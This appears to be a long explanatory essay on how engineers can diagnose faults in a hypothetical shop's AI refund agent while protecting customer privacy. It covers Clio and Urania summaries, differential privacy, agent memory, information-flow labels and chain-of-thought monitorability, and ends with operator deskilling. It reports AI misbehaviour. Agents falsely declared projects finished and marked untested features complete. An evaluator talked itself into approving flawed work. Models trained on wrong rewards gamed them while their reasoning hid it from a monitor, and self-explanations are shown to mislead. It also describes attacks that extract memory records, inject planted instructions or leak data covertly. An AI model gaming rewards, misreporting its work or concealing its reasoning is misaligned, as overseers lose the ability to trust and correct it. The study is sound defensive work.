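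A test copy is the safest place to start. The engineer can use every tool that the live machine lacks, including replay, and she can invent as many claims as she likes, but she may never invent the one that triggers the fault. The customer could give the shop her original message, which may be the only copy if the system deletes its data. The note about coats is harder to recover because the customer never saw it. The shop could let the sealed machine export each memory note after removing customers' details, but it would have to decide this before anything went wrong.

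## Query tools and summaries that return part of the view

Telemetry fixed in advance covers only the faults that someone expected. The shop could instead bar everyone from reading its records directly and provide a tool that answers questions about them. After something goes wrong, an engineer could ask how many late refunds the agent paid last week and what reasons it gave, and the tool would return a few numbers and sentences. More detailed answers would help her find more faults, but they could also reveal more about individual customers.

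### Summaries of a million conversations

Anthropic built such a tool to learn how people use Claude without having its staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. On the shop's refund claims, it would take roughly these steps:

1. A small language model reads each claim and answers a fixed question about it, such as "Why did the agent approve or decline?" Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
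2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups of neighbours.
3. The program drops every group that contains too few claims or too few different customers.
4. A larger language model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
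5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still reveals something private.

The engineer sees only the titles, descriptions and sizes of the groups. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Nobody has to list the possible causes beforehand. If the note about coats led the agent to approve 50 late claims, Clio might group them under the name "Approved late coat returns because a note listed them as faulty", which would point an engineer to the note even if they had never suspected it. Clio can also reveal patterns that no single record shows. At Anthropic, it found many accounts being used to ask for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them.

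### How far to trust a summary

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio sorted the conversations into groups and assigned each group to a topic. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, Clio's accuracy was 84%. It had the list of topics in both tests. Without the list, it still produced mostly sensible groups, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technical troubleshooting.

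These tests measured how well Clio recognises topics, but an engineer wants to know causes. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures don't apply to questions about how a model behaved, and that Claude will answer a question even when a conversation contains little evidence. If the shop asked "What mistake did the agent make?", the tool would probably find a mistake, however small, in every claim, so the question needs an explicit "no mistake" option.

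Badly worded questions produced misleading results when Anthropic opened the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR in 2026. The researchers never saw Claude users' conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had made them misleading.

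The shop could test its questions on invented claims that resemble its real ones, with the coat fault planted in 50 of them. It should also not read much into a group's size. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is.

### Attempts to recover private details

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor graded text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries of single conversations. Nearly all the group descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4.

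Anthropic later gave the results of the outside studies to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

These tests didn't cover an attacker who adds conversations to the data. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio against such an attacker, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and five symptoms, and tried to learn the disease from the group descriptions. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker succeeded for 26% of the targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Every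 disease extracted this way was correct. The researchers left out Clio's final privacy check in these runs, but found it unreliable when they tested it separately.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. Outsiders learn which weeks a study covered only after it ends, and their conversations would have to be randomly sampled from an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's details beforehand, and that a privacy test should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. The attack has not been shown to work against Anthropic's live system. The shop would have less protection, because it handles only 10,000 claims a week and anyone can add text to its data by filing one.

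### A guarantee made of noise

Clio's privacy depends on how well language models follow instructions. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead, by adding random noise to whatever leaves the protected data. Let M be the procedure that turns records into an answer, and let x and x′ be any two sets of records that differ by one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition, under which M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible answers:

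Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ allows for small exceptions. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour's claim is in the data can be at most about 62% sure after seeing the answer.

Suppose the shop wants to release the number of failed runs. One run changes this count by at most 1, so the shop can add noise z from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero:

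p(z) = (ε ÷ 2) × e^(−ε|z|)

Shifting this curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε. When ε is 0.5, that is about 2.8, and the noise stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. If 1,000 runs failed, the released figure will almost certainly be close to 1,000. If three failed, the figure could easily be −2 or 8, and even if none failed, it would be 3 or more about 11% of the time.

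### Why rare faults vanish first

The noise causes more trouble when the engineer doesn't know where to look. Suppose she asks for failure counts for 200 suppliers. Each claim belongs to one supplier, so the shop can release all 200 counts for a single ε of 0.5. But if only one supplier has any failures, about 22 of the others will show three or more. To reduce these false alarms to about one, she has to ignore every count below 9. A fault with 50 failures would easily pass that threshold, but one with three would pass only about 2% of the time.

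Common faults often show up in complaints or in the approval rate, so an engineer needs a query tool mostly for rare faults. Every new fault is rare at first. She could wait for more cases to accumulate, but if a fault causes three failures a week, the agent will have mishandled 30 claims after ten weeks.

She could also ask more questions, but each answer weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the basic rule for combining queries, 20 queries at ε = 0.5 use a total ε of 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, so the combined guarantee is almost worthless. If she asks the same question 20 times and gets fresh noise each time, the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.6. She could then see three failures, but a snoop would also have a good chance of detecting a single customer's claim. Keeping the total at 0.5 would leave 0.025 for each query and raise the standard deviation of each answer to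 57, which would hide even the 50 coat refunds.

Minimum group sizes also hide rare faults. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic looks for abuse, it therefore switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and lets investigators link results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

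### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, applies differential privacy to the whole process of grouping and summarising conversations. It finds the centres of the groups with a noisy version of k-means and skips any group whose noisy size is too small. For each conversation it samples, a language model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to a second language model, which writes the group's description without seeing any conversation.

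Model errors can't weaken the guarantee at this stage, because the model receives only the keywords. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google paper on image prompts, stresses that Urania doesn't depend on a model removing private data perfectly. But the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so a person with many conversations has less protection.

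Urania's summaries lose a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The share fell from 72% at the weakest privacy setting to 8% at the strictest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting used a total ε of about 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because "Russian" wasn't on its keyword list. The shop's engineer would have the same problem if her keyword list lacked "memory note".

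A language model judging pairs of summaries preferred Urania's in 62 to 70% of cases, but Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the missing detail more than the model did. They also tried a simple attack to detect whether a sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, it scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. The attack was too weak to test either system well, so the argument for Urania depends on its proof. Other researchers have since developed alternatives, and *SHIP* (2026) uses Urania as one of five comparison methods with formal guarantees.

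### Asking about logs in plain language

Groups and totals don't explain why a particular refund went wrong. To find out, an engineer could use an agent that searches the logs for her. She might ask how many refunds the shop's agent paid after day 30 without a fault report from the warehouse. The search agent would turn this into a formal query, run it and answer in a sentence. If it left out the warehouse condition, it would also count valid refunds, and its answer would sound just as confident. The tool should therefore display the query, which she can check without reading any claims.

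*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI used such tools to build a product in which agents wrote all the code, about a million lines in five months. People could review the code but didn't have to, and their time for testing became the bottleneck. The team therefore let the agents search logs and measurements, using the query languages LogQL and PromQL respectively. An engineer could ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and an agent could measure the startup time, change the code and measure again.

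Each agent worked on its own copy of the product, which limited what it could see. The copy's logs disappeared when the task ended, so nobody could go back to them to check the agent's conclusions. The agents were developing software, so Lopopolo's account doesn't show how well they would diagnose faults in customers' live data.

Envoy, which makes security software for offices, uses an AI on its production systems, which record who entered which building and when. Mun (2026) explains in *When writing the code is the easy part* that an engineer must first request temporary access and get another person's approval. The AI then reads copies of the databases through a tool that has no commands for changing or deleting anything. The tool replaces sensitive values with stand-ins before the AI sees them. Each person always gets the same stand-in, so the AI can follow someone through several systems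 without learning who they are. If a safety step fails, the tool refuses the request.

According to Mun, checking whether a feature works now takes about ten seconds instead of half an hour, and finding out why something broke usually takes a minute or two instead of an hour. These are the company's own estimates, and Mun doesn't report how often the answers are wrong.

Stand-ins can hide the cause of a problem as well as people's names. If the tool replaced customers' messages, the AI couldn't find an instruction planted in one of them. If it replaced each date separately, nobody could see that the coat was returned after 43 days. The shop could preserve the delay by shifting all the dates in a claim by the same random number of days.

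### How questions can restore the access

People can use a query tool to recover information it should withhold. Each safeguard against this makes some faults harder to diagnose.

| How someone regains access | Safeguard | What the engineer may no longer find |
|---|---|---|
| A question so narrow that it covers one customer | A minimum group size | A fault that has affected only a few customers |
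| Two large totals that differ by one customer | Noise in every answer and a limit on the total ε | A small fault, or the answer to any question after she reaches the limit |
| An agent that may read more than the person asking | The agent gets only that person's permissions | A fault that shows up only in logs she may not read |

Someone could ask a narrow question, such as how many people in a certain village returned a coat because of a skin condition. If the answer is one, a neighbour who knows who returned the coat also learns that this person has the condition. With a minimum group size of 20, the tool would not answer.

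Even with a minimum group size, someone can subtract one total from another to learn about a smaller group. Suppose the tool reports that the shop refunded $412,380 to all customers last week and $412,300 to everyone outside the village. Both groups contain thousands of people, but the difference shows that the village received $80. If only one customer lives there, this reveals her refund. Anthropic gives a similar example with a group of 100 conversations. If the tool reports that 70% had low frustration and 29% had medium, the remaining conversation must have had high frustration, even though the tool withheld that category for being too small. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

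With enough totals, someone can work out every record. Suppose refunds A and B add up to $130, B and C to $110, and A and C to $140. These totals sum to $380 and count each refund twice, so the three refunds add up to $190, and A must be $80, B $50 and C $60. The same algebra would let someone calculate all 10,000 of the shop's refunds from 10,000 suitably chosen exact totals.

Noise prevents this, but dollar totals need more noise than counts because one refund can change a total by its full amount. If the largest refund is $500 and ε is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about $1,400. That much noise hides the $80, but it would also hide a fault that overpaid ten customers by $80 each.

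The tool could save each answer and return it whenever someone repeats the question, so that nobody can average out the noise. But it may not detect that "late refunds" and "payments after day 30" mean the same thing. It's safer to count everyone's queries toward one shared limit, because colleagues could otherwise pool their answers. The engineer may then run out of queries halfway through an investigation because colleagues have used some of them.

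The last row of the table describes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a clerk who may not open customers' messages asks why the shop paid a refund, and the agent quotes from a medical letter in its answer. Envoy's approval for each engineer reduces this risk, but the shop would also have to match the agent's access to what each person may read. But an agent with only the clerk's permissions might see the payment and the policy and miss an instruction hidden in the message. A separate agent with wider access could preserve the diagnosis by giving the clerk only the claim number and sending the evidence to a colleague who may read it.

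## Memory and outputs as indirect access

An engineer who isn't allowed to read the traces or the customers' messages can still learn about the refund agent from its memory and outputs. The note about coats is in its memory, the customer has a letter about her refund, and the bank has a record of the payment. These may be enough to find a fault, even though the agent didn't produce them for an investigator. Strangers can also use them to learn things the shop meant to keep private.

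### Notes for the next session

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so developers split long jobs into sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) addresses this by having the agents keep files. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, a first agent turns a request, such as building a copy of Slack, into a list of features, a progress file, a startup script and a Git repository, which stores every saved version of the code. The list records whether each feature passes its tests. Later agents read these files, work on one feature at a time and update the files for the next agent.

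A person could follow such a project without seeing the agents' reasoning or commands, but some of the files are more reliable than others. An engineer can trust Git's record of changed lines because Git finds them by comparing two versions. The progress file and flags are less reliable because they come from the agent itself. An outside summary, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, mentions that later agents sometimes saw earlier progress and wrongly declared the whole project finished. Agents also often marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

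In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic tried a newer arrangement in which separate agents planned, built and evaluated a program, communicating through files. The builder and the evaluator agreed in writing on criteria for each stage (27 for one stage), and the evaluator then used the program as a customer would. The engineer separated the two roles because agents tend to praise their own work even when it's mediocre. At first the evaluator was also too lenient. It found real problems, convinced itself they were minor, and approved the work. The engineer discovered this in the evaluator's logs and would not have seen it from the approvals alone.

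An agent's finished work can be enough to diagnose a failure. In the same project, a single agent built a program for making video games. The program looked right, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The engineer read the code and, without needing the agent's trace, found a broken connection between the characters' definitions and the part that ran the game.

| What the agent leaves behind | What it can show about the $80 refund | How it can mislead |
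|---|---|---|
| Memory notes | That the agent had classed the supplier's coats as faulty | The agent chose what to write, and may have ignored the note later |
| Version history of the notes | Which words changed, and when | It leaves out anything the agent never saved |
| Messages to other agents | An instruction to approve the claim | The recipient may have ignored it |
| The letter to the customer | An apology for a faulty coat | The stated reason may have played no part in the decision |
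| An explanation on request | The facts that supposedly decided the claim | The model writes it afterwards, and it may not match the computation |

Investigators can also combine these sources, as they did when they matched messages with transcripts after the Hugging Face attack.

### What the agent chose to keep

An agent's notes contain only what it chose to record. Anthropic points out that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. An agent that writes "coats from this supplier are faulty" may leave out that it saw only two such coats, because the number didn't seem important at the time.

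The same loss occurs within a session when an agent replaces earlier text with a summary to save space. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps every event in a separate, append-only log. The agent can work from a summary and go back to the log for details.

Anthropic also moved the log because stuck sessions had been hard to debug when it kept all the parts of an agent in one container, a self-contained computing environment. Engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a software bug, lost network data and a failed container all looked the same. They could have found the cause by opening the container, but it often held customers' data, so in practice they couldn't debug it. With the log outside, the software can replace a failed container and continue from the last event. This makes many repairs unnecessary, but the log may also contain customers' data,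 so Anthropic would still have to decide who can read it.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory files with a log of which agent and session wrote each entry. Developers can restore an earlier version or remove content from the history. If a colleague had removed the text of the note about coats to protect a customer, the shop's engineer would know when the agent wrote the note but couldn't read it.

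She should also check that she is seeing the whole memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, found differences between what the agents stored and what their users could see. A user who deletes everything on the visible list may therefore leave behind something that still affects the agent.

### Errors that outlive their cause

A false entry in an agent's memory can cause errors long after it was written. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted errors in the memory of an agent that answered questions about long conversations with images. Distorting a stored value raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with an undistorted control, and 80% of the distortions were still in memory at the end of the conversation. A distortion raised the failure rate by 68 points when no other record or image supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when one did.

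The wrong answers cited the distorted record 97% of the time. If the refund agent behaved the same way, its explanation would probably lead an engineer to the note about coats. A missing note is harder to find because the agent can't cite it. The experiment used one mid-sized model and 20 scenes, so the percentages could be quite different for other agents.

Deleting a false note may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule in memory can shape an agent's later runs, and how the agent then derives the same rule again from those runs. Suppose the note about coats leads to 50 wrong approvals and the agent keeps a record of each. If the engineer deletes only the note, the agent could conclude from those records that the supplier's coats are usually faulty, so she would have to correct the records too.

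An error can spread through a conversation because the agent stores it or because it affects the next question. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) compared the two and found that storage usually contributed more. Repairing the memory also helped more than repairing the questions, and repairing both nearly eliminated the error. Some errors stayed in memory without affecting any visible answer, so a run of correct refunds doesn't show that the memory is free of errors.

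The cause may also lie several sessions before the failure, among much irrelevant history. *MemTrace* (2026) notes that most methods for diagnosing agents look for a faulty step within a single task. A trace that began with the customer's claim would show the agent reading the note but not how the note was created. The shop therefore has to keep each note's history for as long as the note is in use, which may be much longer than it keeps ordinary traces.

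### Asking the agent why

The engineer could simply ask the agent why it paid. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help people predict what a model will do next. They gave a model a short profile, for example of a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is:

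gain = (A with explanation − A without) ÷ (1 − A without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of its own answers helped more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders can't get from their answers.

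Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men, although its explanation implied that it would let the car continue again.

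These were short questions with two possible answers, while an agent's explanation of a refund would have to cover many steps. But the engineer can use the same test. If the agent says it paid a refund because the supplier's coats are faulty, it should decline the same refund request for another supplier's coat. She can check this on a copy.

An agent that makes good decisions may still explain them inaccurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained a model to make choices according to the invented preferences of 100 characters, without training it to describe those preferences. Between two points in training, its decision score rose only from 0.82 to 0.92, while its score for faithful self-reports rose from about 0.25 to 0.83. Some smaller models made good decisions but had negative self-report scores. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that the agent's explanations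 are accurate, and the shop should test them again after each update.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own state changed with how the researchers framed the situation, although the state stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that explanations, like answers, can vary between runs on the same input. The engineer should therefore ask several times, in neutral words that don't suggest a cause.

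### Private records in an agent's memory

An agent's memory can help engineers diagnose problems, but it can also expose stored requests to outsiders. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested two agents built on GPT-4o, one for health records and one for online shopping, each with 200 earlier requests in memory. An attacker who could only send messages sent 30 to each agent and extracted 50 stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

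Agents of this kind retrieve from memory only the three or four records most similar to each new request, so only those can leak. The attacker's 30 messages caused the health agent to retrieve 55 different records, nearly all of which it revealed. A larger memory exposed more records but a smaller share of the total, 59 of 500 compared with 31 of 50. When the health agent compared requests by meaning instead of spelling, the number revealed from a memory of 200 fell from 50 to 20 with one common method.

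These were research versions of the agents running a 2024 model, and newer models may refuse more often. But the shop shouldn't rely on a refusal if it can keep the records out of reach. Anthropic's memory service allows a separate store for each user and a shared store that agents can read but not change. With separate stores, a stranger's message can't retrieve another customer's claim. The note about coats would belong in the shared store because it applies to everyone, so the shop should check such notes for private details and errors before adding them.

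An agent can leak information to an attacker who never talks to it directly. *FORGETMENOT* showed with Google's Gemini that an agent with memory and tools can pass private information to a third party. If several agents share a memory, a weakness in one can expose what the others have stored.

### Counting what an answer can reveal

The shop could limit what the agent sends out. Suppose a sealed agent answers k questions and each answer contains b bits, so there are 2ᵇ possible answers to each. The number of possible sequences of answers is:

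2ᵇ × 2ᵇ × … × 2ᵇ = 2ᵏᵇ

If two cases lead to the same sequence of answers, nobody can use the answers to tell them apart. So the answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏᵇ cases, even if the questioner chooses each question after seeing the previous answer and the agent is trying to leak a secret. If N cases are equally likely, the chance of naming the right one is at most 2ᵏᵇ ÷ N.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so twenty answers can single out one case among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Fourteen are enough to single out any of the shop's 10,000 weekly claims.

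Diagnosis may need very little information. Distinguishing the five possible causes of the $80 refund takes three yes-or-no answers, because two can distinguish only four cases. The shop could let a sealed checker send out a three-bit code for each disputed refund. The code would be too short to contain the customer's message, but it would be only as reliable as the checker that chose it. The shop would also need to limit the total number of bits released, because a hundred disputed refunds would allow 300 bits, enough to spell out 60 letters at five bits each.

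The bound measures how much information an answer can reveal, but not how sensitive that information is. A single bit can disclose whether someone has a medical condition. When the answers are statistics about many customers, adding noise to them gives better protection.

The bits are also easy to undercount. If the agent can decline to answer, it has three options per question instead of two, and 20 questions allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of answers. If it can choose in which second of a minute to send a yes or no, each answer has 120 possible forms, or about 6.9 bits. The shop can close these gaps by requiring an answer to every question and releasing the answers at fixed times.

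### Why free text is harder

Suppose the agent writes a letter of 100 words and chooses each from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰ possible letters, so one letter could carry up to about 1,329 bits. Most of those letters would be nonsense, so a typical letter carries far less information. But nobody knows exactly how much less, and the shop can't assume that the agent's word choices hide no information. If a polite letter has 20 places where two wordings are equally natural, such as "Hello" or "Dear", those choices can carry 20 bits, enough to identify one case in a million.

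*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) lists paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references among the ways protected records can leave an agent. A filter that searches for names and medical terms can miss all three. To limit such leaks, a shop could have its agent choose from 16 standard letters, so that each choice conveys at most four bits. But its customers would get less helpful replies, and its engineer would lose the agent's account of unusual cases.

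### Labels that follow the data

The shop can also control where data goes without measuring how much a text contains. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps the label attached as a program uses it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work on the idea from 1976. The rule is that data c may go to a destination d only if:

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d)

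Here ℓ is the label, and ⊑ means that d may receive data with c's label. A customer's medical letter might have a label that allows only the claims department to receive it. The software would then stop the agent from quoting the letter to the coat's supplier.

*SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which record who may see the data, from integrity labels, which record how far to trust it. The shop could use integrity labels to stop an instruction in a customer's message from triggering a payment. The system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels messages, tool results and the agent's actions. It checks each tool call before it runs and blocks any call that fails, whatever the agent intended.

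Labels work less well inside a language model, because nobody can trace which part of its input influenced which part of its output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that the only option currently is to assume that every output carries the labels of all the inputs. Once the refund agent has read a medical letter, its log entries, its reply and its next memory note all count as medical, and so does any later claim for which it reads that note. Soon almost everything has the strictest label and the engineer isn't allowed to read it, a problem researchers call label explosion.

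Integrity labels cause a similar problem. Every refund depends on a customer's message, so a rule that blocks all payments influenced by untrusted text would block every refund. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges that strict rules can prevent agents from doing legitimate work and suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source.

A more practical remedy is to keep sensitive text away from the main agent. In a design called Dual LLM, a second model reads the untrusted data, and the model that plans the work never sees it. The shop could have the second model read the medical letter and report only whether it supports the claim. The main agent would receive only that one bit, and the shop could decide that the bit needs no medical label. The engineer could read the rest of the trace, although she would have to trust the second model's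 answer.

### Training that reaches unread reasoning

People can also affect text they never look at. To keep a model's chain of thought informative, developers often score only the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) warns in its title that this may not be enough. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite it for the concern that the same model produces both the scored output and the unscored reasoning.

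In a common form of reward training, a model answers a question q several times, and each attempt consists of reasoning c and an output o. If R is the reward for an attempt and R̄ is the average for the group, the training changes the model's weights in proportion to:

(R − R̄) × ∇ log p(c, o | q)

The reward R depends only on the output, but the second factor gives the change in the weights that would make the whole attempt more likely, including the reasoning. Any reasoning that comes before a high-scoring output therefore becomes more common, even if it did not affect the score.

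Korbak and colleagues describe, but do not test, two further ways developers could indirectly affect a model's reasoning. If developers reward outputs that look good, the reasoning may start to look good too, because the model uses many of the same weights to produce both. If developers read the reasoning to find loopholes in their training and then fix those loopholes, they may, over several rounds of training, select for models whose reasoning reveals less.

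Yan and Hewitt tested what happens when developers reward the wrong thing. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to judge two equally good responses and earned more for preferring the one from Gemini. In the third, it had to write correct code but was rewarded only if the code passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained the same three models with correct rewards.

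The models learned to collect the wrong reward in at least 93% of attempts on the first two tasks and at least 59% on the third. Another model read their reasoning and flagged only 18% of these cases. On the first task, the models wrote about staying within the word limit and then produced answers up to three times too long. On the coding task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to phrases like "Output code". Nothing in the training rewarded concealment. Similarly, a shop's agent that was rewarded for satisfied customers could reason about the 30-day limit and then make a payment on day 43.

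The contradiction between instructions and reward wasn't the only cause. When the researchers removed the word limit from the instructions, the reasoning became even less revealing in two of the three models.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to work out what the reward actually favours and train the model to write it down. A language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and proposes eight descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the one that most improves an untrained model's score. They then train the model again with this description in half of its prompts, but update the weights as if the description were absent, so that the model learns to mention the reward without a reminder. The reader flagged 85% of cases, up from 18%, but also raised more false alarms, including some about models trained with the correct reward. The models still collected the wrong reward in 79%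 of attempts on average, down from 87%, so someone would have to read the warnings and correct the reward.

A model's reasoning can become less useful even when training correctly rewards right answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 puzzle tasks and rewarded only correct answers. They measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at every point and checking whether the model still favoured the same answer. This dependence fell on 19 tasks. On 17 tasks, another model became less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, perhaps because the model couldn't solve those tasks without reasoning.

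Training first on a few good worked examples improved both measures. Adding a reward for reasoning that the answer depended on and that another model could follow also improved both, without reducing accuracy. This reward puts direct pressure on the reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues warn against, but it's less risky than rewarding reasoning that looks harmless. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) takes a similar approach by rewarding reasoning that carries more information about the output. This made concealed behaviour easier to detect in models built for the experiment, but nobody has yet shown that it works on concealment that arises naturally in stronger agents.

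Keeping scores away from the reasoning is also hard in practice. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally scored the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

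## Whether people can still step in

The shop could keep full traces, a stop button and a procedure for emergency access, and still be unable to deal with a fault because nobody remembers how. If the refund agent works well for two years, the clerks who used to decide claims may have left, and the engineer on call may never have opened a trace.

### Hard cases without practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. Operators also have to take over when something goes wrong and the process needs unusual actions, but they are out of practice because the machine has been doing the routine work. An operator who once kept a plant steady with a few small adjustments may now overshoot, and then she can't tell whether a fault or her own correction is causing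 the swings.

Diagnosis suffers because operators know less about how the process behaves and what it is doing now. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to act quickly in an emergency doesn't have that time.

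Even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. If a manager makes them keep a log, they can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

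Her paper is based on earlier studies of operators and reports no new experiment. Taking over from a refund agent is also easier than taking over a chemical plant, since it requires no manual skill and the shop can usually pause refunds for an hour. The shop therefore has more reason to worry about whether its engineers can diagnose faults than about their dexterity or speed.

### Doctors without their AI

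The most direct evidence that people lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI that marked suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Whether the AI was on depended on the date of the examination. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

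Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, though chance could explain why this was lower than the original 28.4%.

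The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested the extra workload might be responsible. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors hurried. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

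A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then lost access to it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before using the AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after losing it, though the margin of error still allows a drop of about five points. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their rate after losing it was 36.3%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on their original rate.

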